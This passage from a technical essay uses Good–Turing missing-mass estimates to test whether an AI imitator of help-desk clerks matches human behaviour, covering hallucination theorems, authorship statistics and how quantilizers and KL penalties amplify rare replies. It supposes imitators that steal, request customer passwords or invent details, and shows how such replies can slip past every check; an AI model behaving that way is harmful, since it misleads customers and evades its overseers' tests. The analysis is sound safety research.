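A language model also gives an exact probability for any particular string, but a single action can have millions of wordings. Subtracting the total probability of the logged wordings from 1 therefore gives only an upper limit on W, because the result includes unlogged wordings of familiar actions. When the engineers grouped the log by exact strings, the Good–Turing estimate was 91%, so even a perfect imitator would give the logged wordings a total of only about 9%. The upper limit would then be about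 91%, although the same imitator's W for paraphrase clusters is about 3%. The limit is useful when it is low, but for free text it rarely is.

Sampling avoids this problem. The engineers draw 2,000 replies from the imitator, sort them into clusters with the same frozen program they used for the human replies, and count those that match nothing on the list. The count follows a binomial distribution, like a held-out novelty count. Imitator replies are easy to generate, so the engineers could draw 200,000 and reduce the standard error to about 0.04 percentage points when W is near 3%.

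People checking an imitator need to sample from it with the settings they will use in practice. One common setting is the temperature. The software divides the model's scores by this number before converting them to probabilities. Suppose an imitator gives each of the nine used buttons 11% and the tenth 1%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which cuts W from 1% to 0.09%.

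The engineers must also test the imitator on the same mix of requests that the clerks handled. In the earlier example, clerks often gave unlogged replies to bereavement requests, but those requests made up only 1% of the total, so the pooled M was 2.6%. If bereavement requests made up 10% of the test set, a perfect imitator would have a W of 7.8%, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that it assigns too much probability to unseen replies.

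Sorting errors matter less if they affect people and the imitator equally. For example, if the program mistakes 2% of familiar replies for new ones, it raises a true share of 3% to about 4.9% in both samples. The errors don't cancel if the engineers sort the human replies by hand and use the program only for the imitator's, or if the imitator writes more formally than the clerks and the program missorts its replies more often as a result. Reading a few dozen of the replies marked as new would reveal most such problems.

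### Replies missing from the imitator's own sample

Suppose 50 of the 2,000 sampled imitator replies occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate from these replies is 2.5%. This is the estimated chance that the imitator's next reply will differ from all 2,000 it has already given, whether or not a clerk ever gave that reply, so it isn't an estimate of W. An imitator that answers every request with the same insult, which no clerk has used, gives no new replies after its first, but its W is 100%.

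In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) ask a language model the same question several times and estimate whether its responses have missed the correct answer. Their method returns a set of possible answers that should include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When the responses may not contain the correct answer, the method can add a label meaning "everything else", which keeps the guarantee but gives the user little information.

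Noorani and colleagues use Good–Turing to estimate the total probability of outcomes not yet sampled, and a related estimator to judge how much one more query would reduce it. Their method stops querying when the expected reduction becomes too small. They derive these rules by assuming that the model's distribution equals the true one. Their practical algorithm drops that assumption, and its guarantee refers to the true distribution. The help desk's engineers can't assume that the imitator's distribution equals the human one, because that is what they want to check, so they can't use an estimate from the imitator's samples in place of M.

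Such an estimate can help to calculate W when an imitator supplies only relative scores. Some models give each action a score s(a) proportional to its probability, but nobody knows the total Z of all the scores. If the scores of the listed actions add up to V, then W = 1 − V/Z, so the engineers need Z. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, studies how to estimate Z from N independent samples when the score of each sampled action is available. One of his estimators solves

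Z = Σ s(a) / [1 − (1 − s(a)/Z)^N],

where the sum runs over the different actions in the sample. The expression in square brackets is the probability that action a appears in the sample at all. Dividing by it gives more weight to actions that could easily have been missed, to make up for similar ones that were.

For example, suppose ten samples contain three different actions with scores of 6, 3 and 1. Solving the equation gives a Z of about 10.7. If the human log contains only the actions with scores of 6 and 3, W is about 1 − 9/10.7, or 16%. The imitator's total probability for actions missing from its own samples is about 7%. Braams notes that the equation has no finite solution when every sampled action is different, so the method is of little use for the exact wordings of long replies.

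### Reusing the log and the fresh replies

The engineers can calculate the Good–Turing interval from the same log that trained the imitator, even though testing a model on its training data usually makes it look better than it is. This works because the interval covers M however they built the imitator.

Let B be the 95% upper limit on M from the log. If an imitator's W is no larger than M, W can exceed B only when M does, which happens in at most 5% of logs. The chance of wrongly rejecting such an imitator is therefore at most 5%, however it used the log, even if it memorised every record.

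The engineers can also check ten imitators against the same B without correcting for ten tests, because if B is a correct limit on M, it is correct for all ten comparisons. When they estimate W from samples, they must also allow for the error in each estimate. For a single imitator, they can split the 5% chance of error between the limits on W and M. If 400 of its 2,000 replies are new, W is at least 18.3%, with a 2.5% chance that this limit is wrong. The distribution-free upper limit on M with the same chance of error is about 8%, so they can reject the imitator.

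If the engineers tune the imitator using fresh human replies, they need a second batch for a valid test of the difference between the imitator and humans. Suppose M is 3%, but by chance 72 of 2,000 fresh replies (3.6%) are new. The engineers try ten temperatures and keep the one that brings W closest to 3.6%. If they then compare the imitator with the same replies, they will find almost no difference, because they chose the temperature to remove it.

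The interval for M from the first batch remains valid because choosing a temperature doesn't change which replies are missing from the log. But it becomes invalid if the engineers use the batch to adjust the grouping. If they add the batch to the log, it no longer provides a held-out count, so they have to calculate a new Good–Turing interval for the enlarged log or collect more replies.

### Interpreting the comparison

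If W is above the upper limit on M, the imitator gives too much probability to replies missing from the log. If W is 20% and the distribution-free limit is 7.6%, the excess is at least 12.4 percentage points. Because probabilities add up to one, the imitator gives the logged replies at least 12.4 points less than clerks do. The total variation distance between the imitator and the clerks is then at least 0.124.

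A W of 5% is harder to judge because it is above the upper limits from the normal approximation (3.4%) and the held-out count (3.8%), but below the distribution-free limit. With 300 singletons the normal approximation is reasonably safe, and the held-out count doesn't depend on it, so the engineers can still conclude that W is too high. The excess needn't be harmful replies, since a language model may have learned to reply like other companies' help desks.

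If W is below the lower limit, the imitator's behavior is less varied than people's. With a W of 0.5%, it gives an unlogged reply once in 200 times, while clerks do so about once in 33. It may have trained on the same log too many times, or the engineers may have set a low temperature. A low W may be deliberate, but the imitator still doesn't reproduce the full range of what clerks do. At the help desk, the held-out interval can detect this fault because its lower limit is 2.3%, but the distribution-free interval can't because its lower limit is zero.

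If W is inside the interval, the check has found no mismatch in the totals, but a small one may remain. For example, if the interval is 2.6% to 3.4% and W is 3.2%, W could exceed the true human probability by as much as 0.6 points. Agreement between the totals also doesn't show which unseen replies the imitator favours.

### How small an excess the check can detect

Suppose 60 of 2,000 fresh human replies and 90 of 2,000 imitator replies are missing from the log. The shares are 3% and 4.5%, so the difference is 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error is

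√(0.03 × 0.97/2,000 + 0.045 × 0.955/2,000) = 0.0060,

or 0.6 points. The difference is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. If W equalled M, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise only about once in 80 comparisons.

Checking whether the two 95% intervals overlap would be less sensitive. The human interval runs from about 2.3% to 3.8% and the imitator's from about 3.6% to 5.5%, so they overlap slightly even though chance would not easily explain the difference.

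More imitator samples would be easy to generate and would strengthen the evidence. If 9,000 of 200,000 imitator replies were new, the difference would still be 1.5 points, but it would be about 3.9 standard errors. Sampling the imitator beyond that would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2,000 human replies.

The number of human replies needed rises quickly as the excess, d, shrinks. If the engineers know W exactly, they need about 4M(1 − M)/d² fresh human replies for the difference to reach two standard errors. For an M of 3%, this gives the following numbers.

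| Excess of W over M | Fresh human replies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 1,200 |
| 0.1 points | about 120,000 |
| 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000 | about 12 million |

Twelve million replies is 1,200 times the size of the help desk's log. Even then, the engineers would detect a true excess of 1 in 10,000 only about half the time, because chance is as likely to reduce the observed difference as to increase it. They would need about 23 million replies for an 80% chance of detecting it.

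The 3% of human replies that are new for ordinary reasons make a small excess hard to detect, because their number varies from batch to batch. If the engineers are worried about one action they named in advance, such as theft, they can ignore the other new replies. If 30,000 fresh human replies contain no theft, the rule of three puts the human rate of theft below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That is enough to reject an imitator that steals more often.

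### A poem attributed to Shakespeare

Statisticians made the same kind of comparison in the 1980s to test whether Shakespeare wrote a poem. In 1985 Gary Taylor, an editor of Shakespeare's works, announced that he had found an unknown Shakespeare poem, beginning "Shall I die?", in a manuscript volume in Oxford. Scholars immediately disagreed about it. In Time's *Shall I Die?*, Edward Tayler of Columbia University called it "second-rate, hack work".

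Ronald Thisted and Bradley Efron already had a way to predict how many new words a genuine poem should contain. In *Estimating the number of unseen species* (1976), they had asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works are 884,647 words long and contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur once and 4,343 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that his next word would be new is therefore 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%.

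In their 1987 paper, *Did Shakespeare Write a Newly-Discovered Poem?*, Thisted and Efron applied this approach to the disputed poem, which is 429 words long. If Shakespeare wrote it, it should contain about seven words (429 × 1.6%) that he had not used elsewhere. It contains nine, according to *Statistics [02]: Shakespear's New Poem* (2021), which reproduces their results.

If the number of new words follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 7, nine or more should occur about 27% of the time, so a count of nine is no reason to reject Shakespeare as the author. Sams and Matthews, in *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship*, found ten new words in the Oxford edition's version of the poem. Against All Odds' *Tests of Significance* (2019), a teaching film, also uses a count of ten and gives about a 25% chance of a deviation at least that large in either direction.

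With only seven new words expected, the test couldn't detect a modest difference between authors. The poem would need 13 new words before the chance of so many fell below 5%. A poet who used words new to Shakespeare's works 1.5 times as often as Shakespeare did would reach 13 only about a quarter of the time.

Thisted and Efron also tested poems by Ben Jonson, Christopher Marlowe and John Donne, and four texts by Shakespeare himself. For every x from 0 to 99, they predicted how many words each text should contain that Shakespeare had used exactly x times. They then examined how the ratio of actual to predicted words changed with x. In their model the ratio is proportional to (x + 1)^β, where β is called the slope. A slope of zero means that the text uses rarer and more common words in the same proportions as Shakespeare did. Marlowe's slope was −0.323, so his ratio for words that Shakespeare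 never used was about 4.4 times his ratio for words that Shakespeare used 99 times.

| Text | New words found | New words expected | Slope in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed poem | 9 | 8.7 | −0.8 |
| Jonson | 8 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| Marlowe | 10 | 10.1 | −4.0 |
| Donne | 17 | 8.1 | −1.5 |
| Shakespeare, *Cymbeline* | 7 | 7.1 | −0.5 |
| Shakespeare, Puck's verse | 1 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Shakespeare, *The Phoenix and the Turtle* | 14 | 7.9 | −1.4 |
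| Shakespeare, fourth text | 7 | 8.2 | −0.4 |

The expected numbers in this table allow for how many rare words each text contains. The disputed poem has 118 different words that Shakespeare used fewer than 100 times, rather than the predicted 95, which raises its expected number of new words from 7 to 8.7.

Judged only by the number of new words, Jonson and Marlowe pass as Shakespeare. Donne fails, with twice the expected number, but Shakespeare's own *The Phoenix and the Turtle* also fails, at more than two standard deviations above its expected number. Matching the expected number is therefore weak evidence that two texts have the same author, and failing to match it doesn't prove that they have different authors.

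The slope distinguished the authors better. According to the Claremont Shakespeare Clinic, Thisted and Efron announced in 1986 that the disputed poem could be by Shakespeare and that the poems by Donne, Marlowe and Jonson could not. The slope is weak evidence that Shakespeare didn't write the Donne poem, because its value of −1.5 standard errors is barely further from zero than the −1.4 for Shakespeare's *The Phoenix and the Turtle*.

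The help desk's engineers can also check several counts. Besides comparing W with M, they could compare the total probability the imitator gives to replies that occur once in the log with the 2% estimated from the doubletons. An imitator that merely copied the log's frequencies would give those replies too much probability.

Later tests suggest that an author may not have one stable distribution of words. Valenza (1991), in *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?*, applied the method to simulated texts and then to real ones. The results were consistent across Shakespeare's plays but not between his plays and his poems, and Marlowe's plays were inconsistent with one another. Most of Shakespeare's known words come from plays, so one of his poems may fail the test because of its genre. Similarly, an imitator can fail because it was tested on a different mix of requests from the one in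 the log.

Sams and Matthews pointed to errors in how Thisted and Efron grouped words. For example, Thisted and Efron matched "pass'd" in the poem with "passed", which occurs three times in the concordance they used, but Sams and Matthews say the correct entry occurs 45 times. Sams and Matthews concluded that such errors could seriously distort the slope, but the count of new words was fairly robust. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and Matthews later said they hadn't published it because it contained major errors.

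### Novelty in language-model text

Researchers have since compared language models with people in a similar way, using n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. They measure the share of n-grams in a model's output that don't occur in its training text, and compare it with the same share in human text that the model didn't train on. The first share corresponds to W and the second to a held-out estimate of M.

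McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?*, compared the novelty of human text with that of text from four language models, including GPT-2. The models' text was much less novel at small scales, such as pairs of related words. It was at least as novel as human text at larger scales, such as the structure of whole sentences, although the models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

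Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) found the opposite pattern in *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They tested the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The models' text was less novel than human text for n-grams of more than four tokens, and more novel for shorter ones. Larger models and sampling settings that restricted the choice of words both produced less novel text.

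The two studies used different models and sampling settings, so their results don't contradict each other. In both, the direction of the mismatch depended on sequence length. An imitator's W can likewise be too high under one grouping of replies and too low under another, so the engineers have to choose the grouping before they see which one gives the result they want.

These models had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of that training by scoring a text's originality according to how little of it could be pieced together from exact or near matches on the web. Professional writers scored about 66% higher than the models, and training the models to follow human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30% on average.

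Such training may therefore make an imitator narrower than the people it copies, but output with little originality or variety doesn't necessarily mean that W is low. A help-desk imitator that gives only three replies has little variety, but its W is 100% if none of the three is in the log. The engineers also need to measure W on the exact version they will use, since the extra training may change it.

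## What a matching total leaves unchecked

Suppose the help desk's imitator passes the comparison. Its W is 3%, M is also 3%, and both figures are exact. The engineers have still compared the imitator with the clerks on only one set, U, the replies missing from the log.

Total variation distance, the largest gap |g(A) − p(A)| over all sets A of replies, takes every other set into account as well. It also equals half the sum of |g(a) − p(a)| over single replies, one of several equivalent definitions that Kalai and Vempala list. Since U is one of the sets,

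|W − M| = |g(U) − p(U)| ≤ TV(g, p).

This is why the 12.4-point gap in the earlier example means the distance is at least 0.124. A gap of zero proves only that the distance is at least zero, which is true of any two distributions.

With W and M both at 3%, the distance can be anywhere from 0 to almost 1. It is 0 if the imitator copies the clerks perfectly. If the imitator is perfect on the logged replies but puts its 3% on replies that no clerk ever gives, the distance is 0.03. If it instead puts the other 97% on a single logged reply that clerks almost never give, the distance is close to 1. The engineers would catch this last imitator by comparing its most common replies with the log, but they have no record of how often clerks give each unseen reply.

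Log loss on fresh human replies depends on where the imitator puts W, as in the toy example of the imitator that sometimes stole. But the engineers don't know what loss a perfect imitator would have, because that depends on how unpredictable the clerks are. They can therefore use log loss to show that one imitator is better than another, but not that either is right.

### Three limits applied to one imitator

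Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1.5%, half of its W, to replies that ask customers for a password or PIN. Clerks never send such replies, and the 10,000 records contain none.

If the imitator puts the whole 1.5% on one reply, such as a request for the customer's online banking password, the engineers can detect this with the limit from Painsky, because 1.5% is 15 times the limit of 0.099%. The limit covers every missing reply at once, so it applies even if the engineers noticed this one only while reading the imitator's output. The reply would occur about 30 times in 2,000 samples, enough to show that the imitator gives it a probability of at least 1%.

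Suppose the imitator spreads the 1.5% evenly over 100 different requests for passwords and PINs. Each then has a probability of 0.015%, well below the limit. Spreading it evenly over sixteen requests would also have passed. Colombi and colleagues object that missing-mass methods can't distinguish one fairly common unseen category from many very rare ones. Limits on single replies have the opposite weakness, since a hundred small violations can each pass.

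The rule of three can still show that the imitator is wrong if the engineers defined the class, "any reply that asks for a password or PIN", without using the log or the imitator's output. The upper limit for the whole class is 0.03%, and the imitator's 1.5% is 50 times that limit.

If nobody named the class, every check passes.

| Where the imitator puts the 1.5% | W against M | Limit of 0.099% on each unseen reply | Limit of 0.03% on a class named in advance |
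|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful reply | passes | fails | fails, if someone named it |
| 100 harmful replies in a named class | passes | passes | fails |
| 100 harmful replies in a class nobody named | passes | passes | no limit to apply |

The engineers might still notice the problem by reading the imitator's replies. Of 2,000 sampled replies, about 60 would be missing from the log, and about 30 of those would ask for a password or PIN. The engineers could then define these requests as a class and test it on fresh human replies, as with the threats earlier. If 1,000 fresh replies contain no such request, the upper limit on the human rate is 0.3%, a fifth of the imitator's 1.5%. Reading helps much less when the harmful replies look ordinary, for example when they give customers the wrong deadline for an appeal.

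### Why a correct total can go with false content

An imitator can get W right while putting it on the wrong replies, and Kalai and Vempala prove that a good statistical model will do this for some kinds of statement. Their theorem is about hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements.

They consider a model trained on n documents drawn independently from one source. Each document contains at most one statement, and all the statements are true. A typical statement says who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. M and N1/n now refer to facts instead of replies. The model then generates documents without a prompt.

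The theorem requires calibration, sparsity and regularity. Calibration means that among all the statements to which the model gives a probability of, say, one in a million, the source's average probability is also one in a million. This is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would meet it. Sparsity means that false statements outnumber true ones by a factor of at least e^s. Regularity means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability.

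With probability at least 1 − γ, the share of the model's output that is false is then at least

N1/n − Mis − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n).

Mis is the miscalibration. To calculate it, one groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, averages the source's probabilities within each group, and takes the total variation distance between this averaged distribution and the model's distribution.

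Suppose there are 10 million documents, 3% of which contain a fact that occurs only once, and a million false statements for every true one. At 95% confidence, the last two terms are 0.006 and 0.17 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 2.8% of the time. With only 10,000 documents, the last term alone is 5.4 points, and the bound falls below zero.

The proof deals with the total and the content separately. If the model is calibrated, W, the probability it gives to unseen statements, can't be far below M, the probability the source gives them. If regularity and sparsity also hold, nearly all of W lands on false statements however the model divides it.

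Kalai and Vempala also use a simple model to show that the bound can't be much higher. With probability N1/n it picks an unseen statement at random, and otherwise it picks one at random from those in the training data. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most N1/n. At the help desk, such a model would have a W of exactly 3% and would pass the comparison with M, although its unseen replies would be random picks from everything a person could type. It would also give each of 1,000 logged replies a probability of 0.097%, whether clerks had sent that reply once or 2,000 times.

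Das and Srivastava separate two conclusions that the theorem combines. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, which follows whenever M exceeds the error terms. The second is that its hallucination rate is close to M, which connects hallucination to the Good–Turing estimate.

The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, meaning those that can't be worked out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* was published in 1977. No rule implies that date, so a model has to learn it from text that states it. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can answer sums it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because most real references occur many times in a large training set. They suggest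 that limited model capacity may explain those errors.

### Models that can decline to answer

The original theorem left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds both. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and the training data sometimes answers the question and sometimes declines to. A singleton is now a question that the training data answers exactly once. With 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

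singleton share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − miscalibration,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, E is 364. If 20% of a billion training examples are singletons, a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday about 18.9% of the time. The same theorem describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact.

Ordinary training tends to produce calibration. The miscalibration term is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training source give to the answers the model rates above a certain threshold. This difference provably equals the slope of the log loss as one scales the model's probabilities for those answers up or down. If the slope isn't zero, rescaling would reduce the loss, so training hasn't finished.

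A developer can still build a model that never hallucinates. The model could look up answers in a fixed list and output "I don't know" for everything else, but it would be badly calibrated. Further training can also make a model less well calibrated. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less well afterwards.

Suppose one help desk imitator passes a request to a manager whenever it is unsure, a reply that is already in the log, while another makes up a reply. The comparison of totals marks the cautious imitator as unfaithful because its W is well below M, but the one that makes up replies can match M exactly and pass.

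### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested the prediction on bigram models, which are very simple models that choose each item using only the one before it. They trained the models on film records that listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, in that order. Such a model picks the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give one comedy the year of another. Miao and Kearns varied the share of singletons by changing how unevenly the training data repeated facts.

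As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is half of what we would expect from the singleton share alone, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less. They also made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Miao and Kearns think this works by concentrating probability on facts the model has already learned well. If so, the method pushes W below M.

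The effect depended on the model. Late repetition made GPT-2 hallucinate more, early repetition reduced its hallucination by 8–10%, and doing both helped neither model. The numerical relationship between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination also varied so much that Miao and Kearns didn't try to turn the theorem into a formula for predicting the hallucination rate. Their experiments support the direction of the prediction for short structured facts that they controlled.

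### From facts to actions

Applying this to an imitator of human actions is an analogy, in which a reply that some clerk would give stands for a true statement and a reply that no clerk would give stands for a hallucination. The theorem would then imply that nearly all of the imitator's unseen replies are ones no clerk would give.

The analogy is weakest at the regularity condition, because unseen human actions are often predictable from seen ones. If a log is full of refunds and store credit, an offer to replace the item is far more likely than an offer to repaint the customer's house. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge the same problem in their lunch example. Some people eat the same thing in the same place every day, and a model that learned their habits could correctly state new facts about their lunches.

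The more general bound allows for some predictability by multiplying the term 3e^(−s)/γ by r, which is the highest probability that any unseen statement is true divided by the average probability. Suppose clerks have 450 unseen replies, the number Chao's formula gave for the log, among a billion possible ones. If nothing distinguishes those 450 from the rest, r is 1 and the term is about 0.009 percentage points. If the log were enough to identify all 450 exactly, r would be about 2.2 million and the term would be far above 100%, so the bound would be consistent with an imitator that makes no mistakes. Real logs fall between these cases, and nobody knows how to measure r for clerks' replies.

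Some parts of a reply are arbitrary even when its general form is predictable. A clerk may write that a parcel is at the Leeds depot and that the customer should ask for Priya. An imitator can learn that clerks give a depot and a name, but it can't infer the right ones from other customers' parcels, so it will tend to invent these details. If the engineers' paraphrase clusters treat all such replies as the same action, and the log contains one such reply, the invented details won't count towards W.

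We can also learn little about harm from the analogy. An imitator may send a harmless reply that no clerk would give, and clerks sometimes send harmful ones.

### Where trained models put the probability

We can directly check whether a model distributes probability correctly among unseen events only if we know the true distribution. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) met this requirement by using a language model to generate the data. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sequence. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

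After about five passes through the data, a GPT-2 model gave the training sequences almost exactly their true probabilities. It still underestimated the probabilities of test sequences, more so for rarer ones. Training on 30 million sequences reduced this error, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

Some underestimation on average was inevitable. LeBrun and colleagues measured error as the log of the model's probability minus the log of the true probability. Averaged over sequences from the language, this error equals minus the KL divergence between the language and the model, which is negative for every imperfect model. The more informative findings are that the underestimation was concentrated in rare sequences and that the models didn't give too much probability to common ones.

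To find out where the probability had gone, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each test sequence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words and word fragments. After enough changes, the model gave the garbled sequences more probability than the source did. This fits the worry about W, but an average error in log probability doesn't measure the garbled sequences' total probability. Raising a sequence's probability from 10⁻⁸⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁰ is an enormous error on a log scale but makes no practical difference.

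LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial language was probably also less structured than a human one. They expected their set-up to make the task easier because the models had the same design as the source. The models were small by current standards, so the errors of newer models may differ in size.

*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports related errors in models that generate graphs, such as the structures of molecules. It compares how often small patterns occur in the training data and in the output. The missing probability was concentrated in the rarest group of patterns, where it was 0.132 to 0.220, compared with at most 0.008 in the more common groups. The models also ranked common patterns by frequency much more accurately than rare ones. They never generated some rare patterns, but this is weaker evidence because a limited sample from a perfect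 model would also miss some.

Language models also give probability to some token sequences that can't occur in their training data. Before training, software splits text into tokens, and it always splits a given text the same way. But a model can produce the same text from a different sequence of tokens, for example by spelling out a word letter by letter. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models give every one of these non-standard sequences some probability, though typically a small one. The correct total for these sequences is zero, so all of that probability is misplaced. This is mostly harmless, because the resulting text can still read normally.

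Research on grammar suggests that looking for replies to which the imitator assigns low probability would be a poor way for the engineers to find the wrong ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, studied 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, each pair nearly identical in meaning. They found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences aren't paired, because it also depends on the sentence's meaning. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. Similarly, an imitator may assign a lower probability to a sensible reply to a strange request than to a harmful reply to an ordinary one.

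## When an optimiser multiplies unseen probability

An imitator with an unseen mass W of 3% gives an unlogged reply to three in a hundred refund requests when it answers them by itself. The rate can be much higher if the help desk uses the imitator as the base distribution for an optimiser, because the optimiser favours replies that score well.

### The quantilizer's limit of 1/q

When a quantilizer keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the imitator's distribution g, it divides the kept probabilities by q. A reply that ranks wholly above the cut-off therefore ends up with g(a)/q, one that straddles it with less, and one below it with zero. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability, we have in every case

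Q(a) ≤ g(a)/q,

which Carey states as a lemma. No reply becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator. Adding this up over all the unseen replies gives Q(U) ≤ W/q.

With q = 0.01 and W = 3%, W/q is 3, so the bound does not limit the probability of an unseen reply. Unseen replies make up 3% of the base distribution and the quantilizer keeps only 1%, so if the unseen replies have the best scores, all of its replies will be unseen. If scores are unrelated to whether a reply is in the log, about 3% of its replies will be unseen, as before. The engineers can find the actual rate for a given score by running the quantilizer and counting unseen replies. The bound W/q is useful because it covers every score they might use.

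If unseen replies must make up at most 1% of the quantilizer's output, whatever the score, then W must be at most 0.01 × q.

| Fraction kept, q | Largest allowed W | Fresh human replies needed, with none new, to show that M is this low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

The last column comes from the rule of three. The engineers can check W the same way by drawing 30,000 replies from the imitator. They also need the human replies, because an imitator with a W of 0.0001 is a faithful copy only if people's M is equally low.

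Even people who meet the limit will usually fail this test. If M is exactly 0.0001, a batch of 30,000 fresh replies will contain at least one new reply 95% of the time. For an 80% chance of finding none, M would have to be about 0.000007. The test can allow a few new replies if the batch is larger. For example, four new replies in 100,000 put the 95% upper limit on M at about 0.00009.

Amplification compounds when the quantilizer makes several choices in a row. If it picks each of three replies separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three can become 1,000 times as likely. Carey avoids this by treating the agent's whole way of performing the task as one action, so the factor of 1/q applies only once. But whole conversations rarely repeat, so if the engineers treated each conversation as one action, M and W would both be close to 100%.

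### A perfect copy fails the same test

The clerks' own M is about 3%, so an imitator that copied them perfectly would have a W of about 3% and a W/q of about 3. The engineers couldn't fix this by improving the imitator, because the log is too small to cover what people do at the level of detail that a hundredfold multiplication requires.

However, a perfect copy's unlogged replies are all ones that some clerk would give, such as offering to replace the item. With a perfect copy, the quantilizer also has a guarantee about harm that doesn't depend on M. If the score leaves out some costs but no benefits, the quantilizer's average unscored cost is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. For example, if clerks' replies have an average unscored cost of 5p, the replies of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 have an average unscored cost of at most £5.

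When a quantilizer samples from a learned imitator, the limit on its average cost depends on the imitator's average cost, not the clerks'. Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 0.0001 to a reply that costs £10,000 and that no clerk would ever give. This adds £1 to the average cost of the imitator's replies and up to £100 to the quantilizer's. Checking the log can't reveal the problem, because the reply isn't in it.

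The guarantee also fails if the score can leave out arbitrarily large benefits as well as harms. A huge unscored benefit from one reply could then offset a huge unscored harm from another in the clerks' average, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful reply. Carey proves that in this case only exact imitation has any guarantee.

In all three of Carey's simulated tasks, the quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping-robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for video pinball, so we can learn little from these results about how useful the guarantee is in practice.

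### How a KL penalty multiplies probability

Instead of a quantilizer, the help desk could use an agent that maximises its average reward minus β times KL(π‖g), where π is the agent's distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best such distribution. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each action a with reward R(a) gives ln π(a) = ln g(a) + R(a)/β + a constant, so

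π(a) is proportional to g(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

The agent therefore also multiplies base probabilities, but by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose one reply has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent gives the reply 2.2% of the time. Halving the penalty to β = 0.05 raises the factor to about 485 million, and the agent gives the reply 99.8% of the time.

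Developers can also set a fixed KL budget, measured in nats (the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms). To give unseen replies a total probability of x, an agent must spend at least

x ln(x/W) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − W)).

When x = 1, this is ln(1/W), which is 3.5 nats if W is 0.03 and 9.2 nats if W is 0.0001. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent give only unseen replies in either case.

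A KL budget is a weaker restriction than a quantilizer's cut-off. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never has a KL divergence above ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and if W is 0.0001 it keeps unseen replies to at most 1%. Another agent with the same W and a budget of 4.6 nats could raise them to about 57%. The engineers would have to cut the budget to 0.036 nats to hold them to 1%. This is because a quantilizer limits how much each reply's probability can be multiplied, whereas KL divergence is an average over the agent's replies and allows a large increase in a few of them.

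Neither kind of agent can give a reply whose base probability is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about the KL penalty, which would be infinite for such a reply.

### Why a careful imitator doesn't rule out what people never do

The arithmetic so far takes W as given. Cohen and colleagues ask how much probability an ideal imitator would give to behaviour that its demonstrators would never show, and whether a KL budget could stop an agent from using it.

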